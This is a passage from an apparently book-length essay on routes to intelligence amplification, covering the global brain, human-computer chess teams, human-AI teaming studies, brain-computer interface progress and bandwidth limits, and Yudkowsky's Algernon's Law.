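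The 2005 talk also listed another route to the singularity, large numbers of small communicating devices. Vinge (2010) called this "Digital Gaia" and described networked sensors and processors spread throughout people's bodies and everything they make. He considered it a credible path. He said enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on human-centered possibilities such as IA and uploading, which were only part of what was coming. He compared the likely result to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared within a geologically short time.

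By then he was more direct about the limits of the human routes. The human part of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine part can grow much more. Biological life, he said, "doesn't have legs" in this context. He thought extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could also come gradually. He paraphrased a suggestion by the writer David Brin that computers might form an extra layer of the brain and leave desires and goals to the organic part. Licklider had similarly left goals to people.

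In a later interview with Marshall in *Time Will Tell*, Vinge still found IA very attractive and thought humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement. Marshall asked how anyone could know that a singularity had happened. Vinge answered that if it grew out of IA, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and find the proof as obvious as balancing your checkbook.

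In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it separately, then used three AI systems to help write a guide that people could read. The second draft was 265 pages long and still left thirteen statements in the argument unproved. A mathematician working with Claude is a case of IA by Vinge's broad definition, but the team produced a correct proof before human readers could follow it.

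## Human-computer teams and networked groups

Vinge's second route to the singularity, a computer network that "wakes up" along with its users, needs no surgery or new biology. Neither does his proposal for human-computer chess teams. Both depend on people and machines achieving more together than the best of them achieves alone.

### Metaman and the global brain

Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993) described humanity and its machines as one living thing, by analogy with the origin of multicellular life. Half a billion years ago, some loosely associated single-celled organisms became so interdependent that they formed bodies, with abilities no cell has. Stock thought that trade, transport and communication had joined people in the same way over the past century. The resulting organism, Metaman, has its memory in minds, libraries and data banks. Travelers, mail and electronic messages make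 up its nervous system, and its large-scale behavior emerges from countless separate market, political and technical decisions. Moravec found the analogy convincing in his review of the book, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*. Vinge (2005) listed the book as a reference for the possibility that the Internet attains life and intelligence.

Stock suggested that people would be part of Metaman indefinitely. Moravec disagreed, arguing that "old-style humans will not long remain competitive components" because automation was already squeezing them out of productive work.

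Francis Heylighen, who studied cybernetics at the Free University of Brussels, objected in *The Global Superorganism* that Stock and similar writers mostly pointed out analogies without analyzing the mechanisms behind them. He and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to supply such a mechanism in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). They proposed that the web should first learn, by strengthening the links that many people follow and weakening the rest, much as connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

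The network could then "think" by spreading activation. A user's question would activate a few documents, and software agents would carry the activation along the links, dividing it according to each link's strength. Documents that received activation from several directions would score highest. Suppose your dog keeps licking the mirror and you look for information about it. A keyword search finds nothing unless somebody has written about dogs licking mirrors. Spreading activation could get from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so find a document about animals that like to touch glass.

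At the highest level, the web would form new concepts and rules from the information it held. People would remain part of the system, because software that found a gap or contradiction would refer it to whoever was most likely to understand the problem. With good enough neural interfaces, a thought might pass from one user to the web, then to another user and back.

### The experiment with 150 nouns

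Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested the learning stage. They took the 150 most frequent English nouns, linked them with small random weights and invited Internet users to browse. Each visitor saw one noun above the ten most strongly linked to it, and chose the closest association, which brought up a new list. Three rules turned these choices into weights:

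- Frequency: going from A to B adds 1 to the link from A to B.
- Transitivity: going from A to B and then to C also adds 0.5 to the link from A to C.
- Symmetry: going from A to B adds 0.3 to the link from B to A.

The transitivity and symmetry rules add new candidates to a word's list, and the frequency rule keeps the ones people use. More than 600 people took part in each of two runs, and only the second used the symmetry rule. At the start, "table", "order" and "figure" headed the list for "mind". After visitors had made 4,200 choices across the network, the top words were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The nouns also formed sensible groups, such as one for time that contained "century", "evening" and "week". Words that few visitors reached stayed poorly connected, especially in the first run, because popular words kept attracting more traffic.

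The network did learn, but the associations it learned were ones that almost any English speaker already has. Heylighen, in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, expected a brain-like network to learn, think, solve problems and discover new concepts. Those functions describe the kind of system to look for, but not how well it must perform. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is much stricter and excludes even the scientific community. A reasonable test for a network is whether it regularly solves problems that neither its ablest users nor its software can solve separately, and whether it can apply that ability to a new question as quickly as one mind would. Large scientific collaborations meet the first condition but not the second.

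Even a network that passed might have no common purpose. Heylighen and Bollen were hopeful about pooling knowledge, which loses no value when people share it. They were much less sure that users' conflicting interests could merge into shared goals, and declined to make predictions.

Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* cited wikis, social networks and personal recommendations as signs that the net was becoming a nervous system for humanity. Heylighen and Bollen had also expected millions of users to solve an old problem in AI by supplying the enormous number of common-sense facts that a machine needs. Users did write those facts down, and AI companies used the text to train language models. The network thus contributed to AI systems that run separately from it.

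### Advanced chess

Chess is a good test of whether a team plays better than its best member, because every game has a result and players have numerical ratings. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried playing with a computer's help.

In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played six games of "advanced chess" against Veselin Topalov. Each had a PC running a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. The Independent reported two wins each and two draws, after which Kasparov won a five-minute play-off. Its columnist, Polhill (1998), called the match "an utterly futile exercise" in *Chess* and thought the only decent chess came in the play-off, when neither man had time to use his laptop.

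Kasparov explained in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the computers had canceled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, though six games are little evidence. The match could not show whether a person with a computer was stronger than the computer alone, because both players had the same help.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated in the main section. With four competitors left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster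 using a computer.

Four days later, a team called ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had a strong colleague and computers. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. They used three ordinary computers. Some onlookers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them.

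The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each man investigated different lines, and when one found a strong one, they examined it together and compared different programs' evaluations. They knew which positions each program tended to misevaluate and how, and they looked further ahead than the programs' searches.

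Preparation also mattered. In the third game of the final, the only decisive one, they switched to an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of online games. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game he had found months before. When they played it, they had two more minutes on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60 minutes. On move 23, they rejected the move the programs rated highest. They thought Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his center pawns, and they chose a move that would force him to displace his queen to do so.

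Kasparov summed up the result by saying that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. His summary fits what ZackS did, but as a general rule it rests largely on one tournament, and the winners thought they had probably been losing one of their earlier games.

### When the human partner stopped helping

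Two years later, the machines did better. The sixth freestyle event, in June 2007, had 112 participants, and a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in the main stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then finished only sixth in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reported that Vasik Rajlich won, working with his wife Iweta, an international master. Rajlich had written Rybka, a leading chess program, so he knew the weaknesses of such programs unusually well.

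In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by programs playing alone. When he ranked performances by how often they matched the stronger program's choice of move, the freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly under half. The programs with the smallest errors had more time per game, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams. People were probably still adding something to the teams' play, but not much.

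The freestyle series ended in 2008, but the programs kept improving. By December 2014, the best one was rated about 3300 (Regan, *The New Chess World Champion*, 2014), almost 450 points above any person. Under the rating system, a gap that large means the best human should score about 7 per cent against the program.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, could still find winning ideas that programs missed. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) gives an example from 2017, a new twelfth move against the Russian champion. Programs searching at a shallow depth evaluated it as losing a piece, but Edwards had worked out in advance that it was very strong.

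According to Edwards, this changed within about two years, when programs began to use neural networks. He won his title with only two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. He thought the main remaining hope was slow maneuvering behind fixed pawns, with plans too long for a program to calculate. In one game, he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step in his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

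The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and ten people shared the title. Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* lists 126 draws and ten wins, all of which followed the sudden death of one of the players. If some finalists had still been adding useful strength, at least a few of the other games should have had a winner. The draws alone don't prove that people contributed nothing, however, because chess played well enough by both sides may always end in a draw.

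### Experiments outside chess

Most work has no rating system for comparing people, AI and teams of the two, so researchers run experiments. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured all three. On average, the teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

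The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. Combinations looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

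The same person can help a weak machine and hinder a strong one. Suppose that someone reviewing a machine's answers corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones. If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, the review raises accuracy to 78 per cent. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to 88 per cent. To keep helping, the person has to get better at recognizing errors as they become rarer. Cramton and Stephen managed this in 2005, but by 2022 Edwards could hardly do it.

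Later trials used language models, which people can question and correct. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to judge what might be wrong in written medical scenarios and what to do about it. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The models tested alone received the full written scenario, whereas users often left out details when they described it. The trial therefore shows how much accuracy can be lost when people and models communicate poorly, and models might recover some of it by asking better questions.

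Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, even though they were probably more capable than it was, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Programming tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the mistaken belief is a reason not to rely on users' own impressions of whether a human-computer team works.

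### A lasting route or a passing stage

In 2018, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that any useful combination of person and machine would last at most ten years before the person became a liability. A reader of *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) objected that games with limited options and complete information can't be generalized to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had themselves drawn general lessons from chess teams.

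The objection is the best case for teaming as a lasting route. A chess program has a fixed goal and complete information about the position. An architect's computer needs information about what the client wants, and a doctor's may need facts that only the patient knows. People can supply such goals and private information even to a machine far more capable than they are. Chess teams also outlasted Gwern's limit in at least one form. Programs had overtaken grandmasters by about 2004, but Edwards was still improving on them in 2017.

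The strongest argument for the other side is that nothing keeps machines at a level where a person's judgment helps. The bird and hotel experiments differ only in which partner was stronger, the person in the first and the machine in the second, and AI progress keeps moving tasks into the second group. Good procedure can delay this shift, as it did in chess, but a team that learns to defer whenever the machine is right only matches the machine.

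This second case is stronger where the aim is superhuman intelligence. People may always need to tell a machine what they want. That gives them a say in how the machine uses its intelligence, but it does not make the team more intelligent. To keep contributing intelligence of their own, people would have to improve about as fast as the machine, which better teamwork alone cannot achieve.

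## Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system into a computer, or writes signals back. Enthusiasts hoped that BCIs would go beyond human-computer teamwork, which leaves the brain unchanged, and make the computer part of how a person perceives, remembers and thinks.

### What futurists expected

In 1993, Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. *The restless brain* gives the same figure for the output of the retina. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated an upper limit of 100 million bits per second, based on a million nerve fibers that each fire up to 50 times a second and carry about 2 bits per pulse.

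In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that within three decades engineers would perfect high-bandwidth pathways into the brain. He also expected that neural implants to improve memory and reasoning, as well as sight and hearing, would be coming onto the market by then.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the idea famous by experimenting on himself. In August 1998 a doctor put a small radio chip under the skin of his arm, where it stayed for nine days. Computers in his department detected the chip, opened doors for him and switched on lights. The chip identified him as a key card would and had no contact with his nerves. Warwick received his first neural interface in 2002, when surgeons placed 100 electrodes in a nerve of his arm. He used the signals to control a robotic hand.

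### How a BCI reads intentions

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses, or spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimeter of a neuron picks up each spike as a tiny change in voltage. The electronics amplify the signal, filter out slow fluctuations and count the spikes in short intervals, often about 20 milliseconds long. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but they record the blurred sum of signals from millions of neurons through the skull.

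A program called a decoder turns these counts into commands. To calibrate it, researchers ask the user to attempt or imagine known movements and record how each neuron responds. Suppose one neuron fires 10 times a second at rest, 20 times when the user tries to move a hand right and 5 times when the user tries to move it left. A rise to 18 is then evidence for "right". A single neuron is unreliable, so the decoder gives each neuron a weight and adds up the evidence from all of them to set the speed and direction of a cursor.

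Many decoders also use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next movement from the last one and corrects the prediction with the newest spikes. The user sees or hears the result at once and learns to control it better. *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* describes an almost completely paralyzed volunteer who used such a decoder to produce vowels through a synthesizer, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. With practice, his success rate rose from 45 to 70 per cent.

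### The experiments of 1998 and 1999

In 1998, the neurologist Philip Kennedy and the neurosurgeon Roy Bakay of Emory University published the first case of long-term recording from inside a paralyzed person's brain. Their electrode was a glass cone 1.5 millimeters long, containing two gold wires and substances that encourage nerve growth. Nearby neurons grew into the cone over one and a half to three months, and this kept the signal stable. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes the first patient, a woman with late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She learned to move a cursor up and down, and the implant worked for 76 days, until her death. A later patient, paralyzed by a stroke, spelled about three letters a minute with the help of some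 remaining muscle signals.

In 1999, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, reported that two people with advanced ALS had learned to spell words using a brain-computer interface that needed no implant. The patients trained for months to make a slow voltage on the scalp more positive or more negative at will. A computer showed half of the alphabet, and the patient selected it or let it pass. The computer kept halving the selected set until one letter remained. Each choice took about four seconds. Patients using the system chose correctly 65 to 90 per cent of the time and wrote between 0.15 and 3 letters a minute.

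In the same year, John Chapin, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever that moved a robot arm, which brought them water. The researchers recorded several dozen neurons in each rat and worked out how to predict the lever's movement from the neurons' activity. They then disconnected the lever and let the neural signals drive the arm. Four of the rats, those with more than 25 task-related neurons, regularly got their water this way. With further training they moved the lever less, and some stopped moving it.

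### Measuring the rate

Researchers compare such systems by the information that each selection conveys. The standard formula is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of options, P is the probability that the system registers the intended one, and B is the number of bits per selection. A perfect selection would convey log₂ N bits. The other two terms are negative. They subtract the remaining doubt about whether the system was right and, if it was wrong, which of the N − 1 other options the user meant.

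For 26 letters at 90 per cent accuracy, the formula's three terms are 4.70 (log₂ 26), −0.14 and −0.80, which add up to about 3.8 bits per choice. For Birbaumer's two-way choices, the formula gives 0.53 bits at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.07 at 65 per cent. The less accurate patient therefore needs about eight times as many choices to say the same thing, which helps explain why the patients' speeds differed so much.

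At 3.8 bits per letter, three letters a minute is about 0.19 bits per second, roughly one five-hundredth of the 100 bits per second Vinge had in mind for stroke patients. To reach that rate, a patient would have to select more than 26 letters a second, or about 320 words a minute, which is twice the pace of a comfortable spoken presentation. Matching the optic nerve's million bits per second would take about 265,000 letters a second.

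The formula treats every letter as equally likely, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information. Zheng and Meister therefore calculate that a fast typist, at 120 words a minute, produces only 10 bits per second. By their measure, Vinge's supposedly modest figure of 100 bits per second would be 1,200 words a minute, far faster than a healthy person can speak.

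### From cursors to speech

BrainGate, a research program that began at a company and later moved to a group of universities, replaced the glass cone with the Utah array, a grid of about 100 silicon needles. Its first participant, in 2004, was Matt Nagle, who was paralyzed from the neck down after a stabbing. *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that Nagle could still speak. He used the array to move a cursor, open simulated e-mail and control a television.

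Communication then became much faster, mostly because researchers stopped asking people to point at letters:

| Year | Method | User | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Two-way choices, scalp electrodes | People with ALS | 0.15–3 letters a minute | 10–35% of choices |
| 2017 | Cursor on a screen keyboard | Fastest of three BrainGate participants | 39 correct characters a minute (about 8 words) | Already deducted |
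| 2021 | Attempted handwriting | Man with a spinal injury | 90 characters a minute (18 words) | About 6% of characters |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, electrodes in the cortex | Woman with ALS | 62 words a minute | 24% of words |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, electrodes on the brain's surface | Woman paralyzed by a stroke | 78 words a minute | About 25% of words |
| 2024 | Attempted speech, electrodes in the cortex | Casey Harrell, who has ALS | About 32 words a minute in conversation | 2.5% of words |

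Handwriting helped because the neural patterns for an "a" and an "m" are easier to tell apart than those for straight movements to neighboring keys. In the speech systems, a neural network estimates many times a second which sound the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely sentence. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from patterns in English that the language model has learned. The 62-word-per-minute system got 24 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9 per cent with one of 50.

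Sixty-two words a minute is about 5 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's measure, a twentieth of Vinge's figure, but it is enough for a conversation. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reported that Harrell could talk for twelve hours at a stretch. Implants can also last. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which covers twenty years of BCI research, found that most of the Utah arrays in 14 people could still decode intended movements, in one case after 7.3 years.

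Devices outside the skull remain far slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse but always averaged less than 0.5 bits per second with the BCI.

### The companies in late 2026

Elon Musk's company Neuralink, founded in 2016, uses a robot to sew flexible threads with about a thousand electrodes into the cortex. Vance's *The Merge* profiled its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who received the implant in 2024 and can move a cursor by thought. Neuralink reported that he reached 8 bits per second in a clicking task, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, a pivotal trial, which is designed to supply the main evidence for permission to sell the device. According to Silverman's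 *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work, and people with ALS may be eligible for the new trial. The company did not say how many people it would recruit.

Surgeons implant Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, without opening the skull, by passing it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) described the company as preparing its own pivotal trial. On November 12, Synchron paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation device in the United States, Australia and Canada because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the implanted electronics. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组*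 (2026) reported that Synchron had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not ordered the pause. Ten people had received the first-generation device, and one had used it for more than five years. That device's signals had an average bandwidth of 233 hertz, which is the range of frequencies it records and gives little indication of how many bits per second a user can communicate.

Paradromics, which is at an earlier stage, announced in September 2026 that the first participant in its early feasibility study had used its Connexus implant to speak in real time. The participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The company had previously reported more than 200 bits per second in sheep. It played sequences of sounds to the animals and tested how accurately the sounds could be identified from recordings of the auditory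 cortex. That rate is twice Vinge's figure for patients, but it measures how much information the implant can record, not how fast a user can communicate.

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding. It began as a research laboratory, with no device in human trials. It aims to interact with neurons through molecules and carry the signals by ultrasound, without placing electrodes in brain tissue. Neuralink is also exploring alternatives to wires. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the cortex and extend into it. Electrodes or a camera would read these cells and light would stimulate them, though the patent does not show that the design works. Kennedy's cone relied on growth in the opposite direction,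 from the brain into the device.

### Restoring a function and raising intelligence

All of these trials aim to restore abilities that most people already have. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, describes a man with a spinal injury who could feed himself again by using electrodes in his motor cortex to control 36 electrodes that stimulated his arm muscles. His brain could still produce the signals for reaching, so the implant only had to carry them past the injury.

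Restoration also gives engineers a clear target, because they know what sentence a participant was asked to say and can train the decoder on it. Amplification lacks one when the goal is an idea that no human has had, because nobody can supply the correct neural pattern. A speech implant is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person who used the 62-word-per-minute system instead of natural speech would talk at less than half the usual speed and get a quarter of the words wrong.

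Among brain-computer interface studies, a 2018 memory experiment came closest to cognitive enhancement. Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They modeled the activity that accompanied successful remembering and stimulated the same region with matching patterns. Scores on a picture-memory test rose by about 35 per cent. Epilepsy often impairs memory, however, so the experiment did not show that stimulation can raise a healthy person's memory above the normal range. Nor did it show that stimulation improves reasoning.

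Patients may want both restored function and enhancement. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* describes a retired surgeon who lost much of his language after a stroke. He hoped above all to talk effortlessly with his family and friends, but when asked about superhuman abilities, he cheerfully said yes to those too. The same paper criticizes what it calls the "bandwidth paradigm", the belief that more channels and faster sampling will by themselves keep expanding what BCIs can do.

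### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence soon, partly because of the risks of surgery. These include infection, bleeding, electrodes that move and loss of mental function. A severely disabled patient may reasonably accept them, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

Later experience supports the objection. Soon after Arbaugh's operation, most of the threads in his brain slipped out of place, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to make better use of those that remained. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published complications and found the patient groups too small, and the long-term follow-up too patchy, to call any type of implant generally safe. Synchron reduces the surgical risk by inserting its implant through a vein, but the electrodes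 have to record through the vessel wall and can reach only areas near suitable vessels. Safer surgery would weaken this objection but would not answer Bostrom's others.

He also argued that healthy people already have an excellent connection to computers. The eye sends the brain almost ten million bits per second, by his figure, and the visual cortex is highly specialized in extracting meaning from them. A screen can use both without surgery. Readers are limited by the time they take to understand a page, so delivering it faster would not help.

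Attempts to replace the natural connection show how good it is. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work with implants that stimulate the retina, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. That assessment is now somewhat too harsh. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels meaningfully improved the sight of 26 of 32 people who had lost their central vision, and many could read letters again. But this is still far short of normal sight, which a healthy user of Vinge's optic link would have to give up or share.

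A brain that received thoughts directly from another brain would still have to interpret them. Computers can exchange files because they use common formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. Bostrom thought brains would have to learn to interpret one another's signals, much as they learn a language.

### Ten bits per second

Musk founded Neuralink because he thought people communicate with computers too slowly. He wanted a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain such that we can be symbiotic with AI", partly as a safety measure. Zheng and Meister replied that the fingers are not what slows people down. They collected measurements of how much information people use per second in tasks from typing to video games, and found that it was around 10 bits.

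Zheng and Meister's most useful examples separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who memorized one in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second. The champion at memorizing a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second. People don't take in information much faster than they can act on it, which they should if slow hands were the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* likewise concludes that "telepathy" with machines would be rather useless, because it would run at about talking speed.

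The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same survey lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages, while its own calculation for a spoken presentation in English gives 13. The results depend partly on how much information each study assigns to predictable words. Even the highest estimates, about 50 for recognizing objects, are half of Vinge's 100 and a tiny fraction of his million.

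A better objection is that these tasks measure only what people remember or do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the estimate but notes that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that its size is an open empirical question. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. The first gains are large because more electrodes reduce errors and bypass damaged nerves, but after that, speed depends on how fast the user forms and confirms the next intention.

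Users need to confirm what an implant expresses because a sensitive implant also picks up words they do not want to say. In 2025, researchers at Stanford decoded silent inner speech in people with implants and found that the decoder sometimes picked up private thoughts, such as silent counting. They added a password that the user had to think before decoding began. The password protects privacy, but if people must approve everything they express, reading more of the brain will not speed up communication proportionally.

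Jiang makes a related argument about implanting skills in the brain. A pianist's skill is fitted to the strength, reach and sense of touch of their own hands. Copying the pianist's cortical activity into another person would not give that person the match between brain and body that practice produces. Stimulation might speed up learning, but an instantly implanted skill would have to fit a body that had never used it.

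### What BCI developers answer

Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, largely accepts the low estimates of the speed of human thought. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that a perfect mind-reading device could send everything a person decides over a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959. He defends high-capacity implants on the grounds that the device must record far more than it transmits, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a license plate. This is a good answer to the objection that ten bits per second make a thousand electrodes unnecessary, and progress in speech decoding supports it.

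Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person, and that a paralyzed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words. In his other reply, Angle agrees that these are useful but says that people want the experience of seeing their children's faces and moving their own limbs. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and the right hoop for a dog. The player enjoys throwing the ball, even though each decision conveys only one bit.

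That argument strongly supports better prostheses and perhaps new kinds of entertainment, but it does little to support intelligence amplification, because a richer experience of throwing a ball does not make anyone better at solving problems. Angle even remarks that if the mind is slower than the body, our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

A slow connection could still amplify intelligence, because a question of a few dozen bits can start an enormous computation. Licklider's plan for symbiosis depended on this. But a keyboard or microphone can also carry the question. To offer more than these devices, an implant would have to improve the user's thinking between questions, for example by letting a chess player examine many lines at once. Zheng and Meister observe that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time and that nobody knows why the brain works this way, so engineers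 do not yet know what such an implant should change.

Bostrom considered the extreme case, in which the implant does so much of the thinking that it amounts to a human-level AI. Its makers could then run it just as well on a computer outside the skull, without surgery.

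## Drugs, surgery and genetic enhancement

The last of Vinge's four routes, improving the human intellect by biological means, needs no connection between brain and machine. In the 1990s, transhumanists hoped to do it with drugs, surgery or changes to the genes that children inherit.

Of the three methods, drugs seemed closest to practical use. A popular book of 1990, *Smart Drugs & Nutrients*, recommended piracetam and other compounds that supposedly improve memory. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) also expected "personality pills" that would help people overcome shyness, eliminate jealousy or become more creative. He also listed gene therapy, and a symposium that year discussed adding whole chromosomes to embryos. Yudkowsky was the main advocate of surgery. By his own count, the "neurohacker" community had two members, himself and the philosopher David Pearce, who wanted to use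 drugs to make people happier. Yudkowsky also gave the best-known argument for expecting every such project to have drawbacks.

### Algernon's Law

In *Sites* (November 1996), Yudkowsky announced a rule that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He named it after Algernon, the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. The 1999 revision of Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) limits the rule to a "simple major enhancement to human intelligence".

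According to this argument, the human brain expanded enormously and recently. Its newest mechanisms have had little time to become dependent on one another, so a simple mutation could have improved them with few obstacles. But simple mutations have already occurred by chance, and one that made people much more intelligent without a comparable disadvantage would have spread through the population. Any simple mutation that would greatly increase intelligence but that people still lack must therefore reduce survival or reproduction in some way.

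Yudkowsky compared the law to Murphy's Law, which engineers need to know even though it has exceptions. He thought that people could outwit it, but not by accident, and he described three ways to do so:

- What is bad for a person's genes may not be bad for the person. Evolution gave people boredom and burnout, for example, to keep them from spending all their energy on goals that do nothing for reproduction.
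- Designers can combine several changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another. Evolution would need eons to assemble such a package.
- An enhancement that damages some abilities may still be worthwhile if it raises another higher than anyone has had before. Humanity as a whole could then solve a wider range of problems.

The third approach, which he called Specialization, would give one mental ability more neurons and others fewer. The surgical scheme he published for producing such specialists was indefensible, because it would have meant experimenting on the brains of healthy children to test a guess about how emotions control thought.

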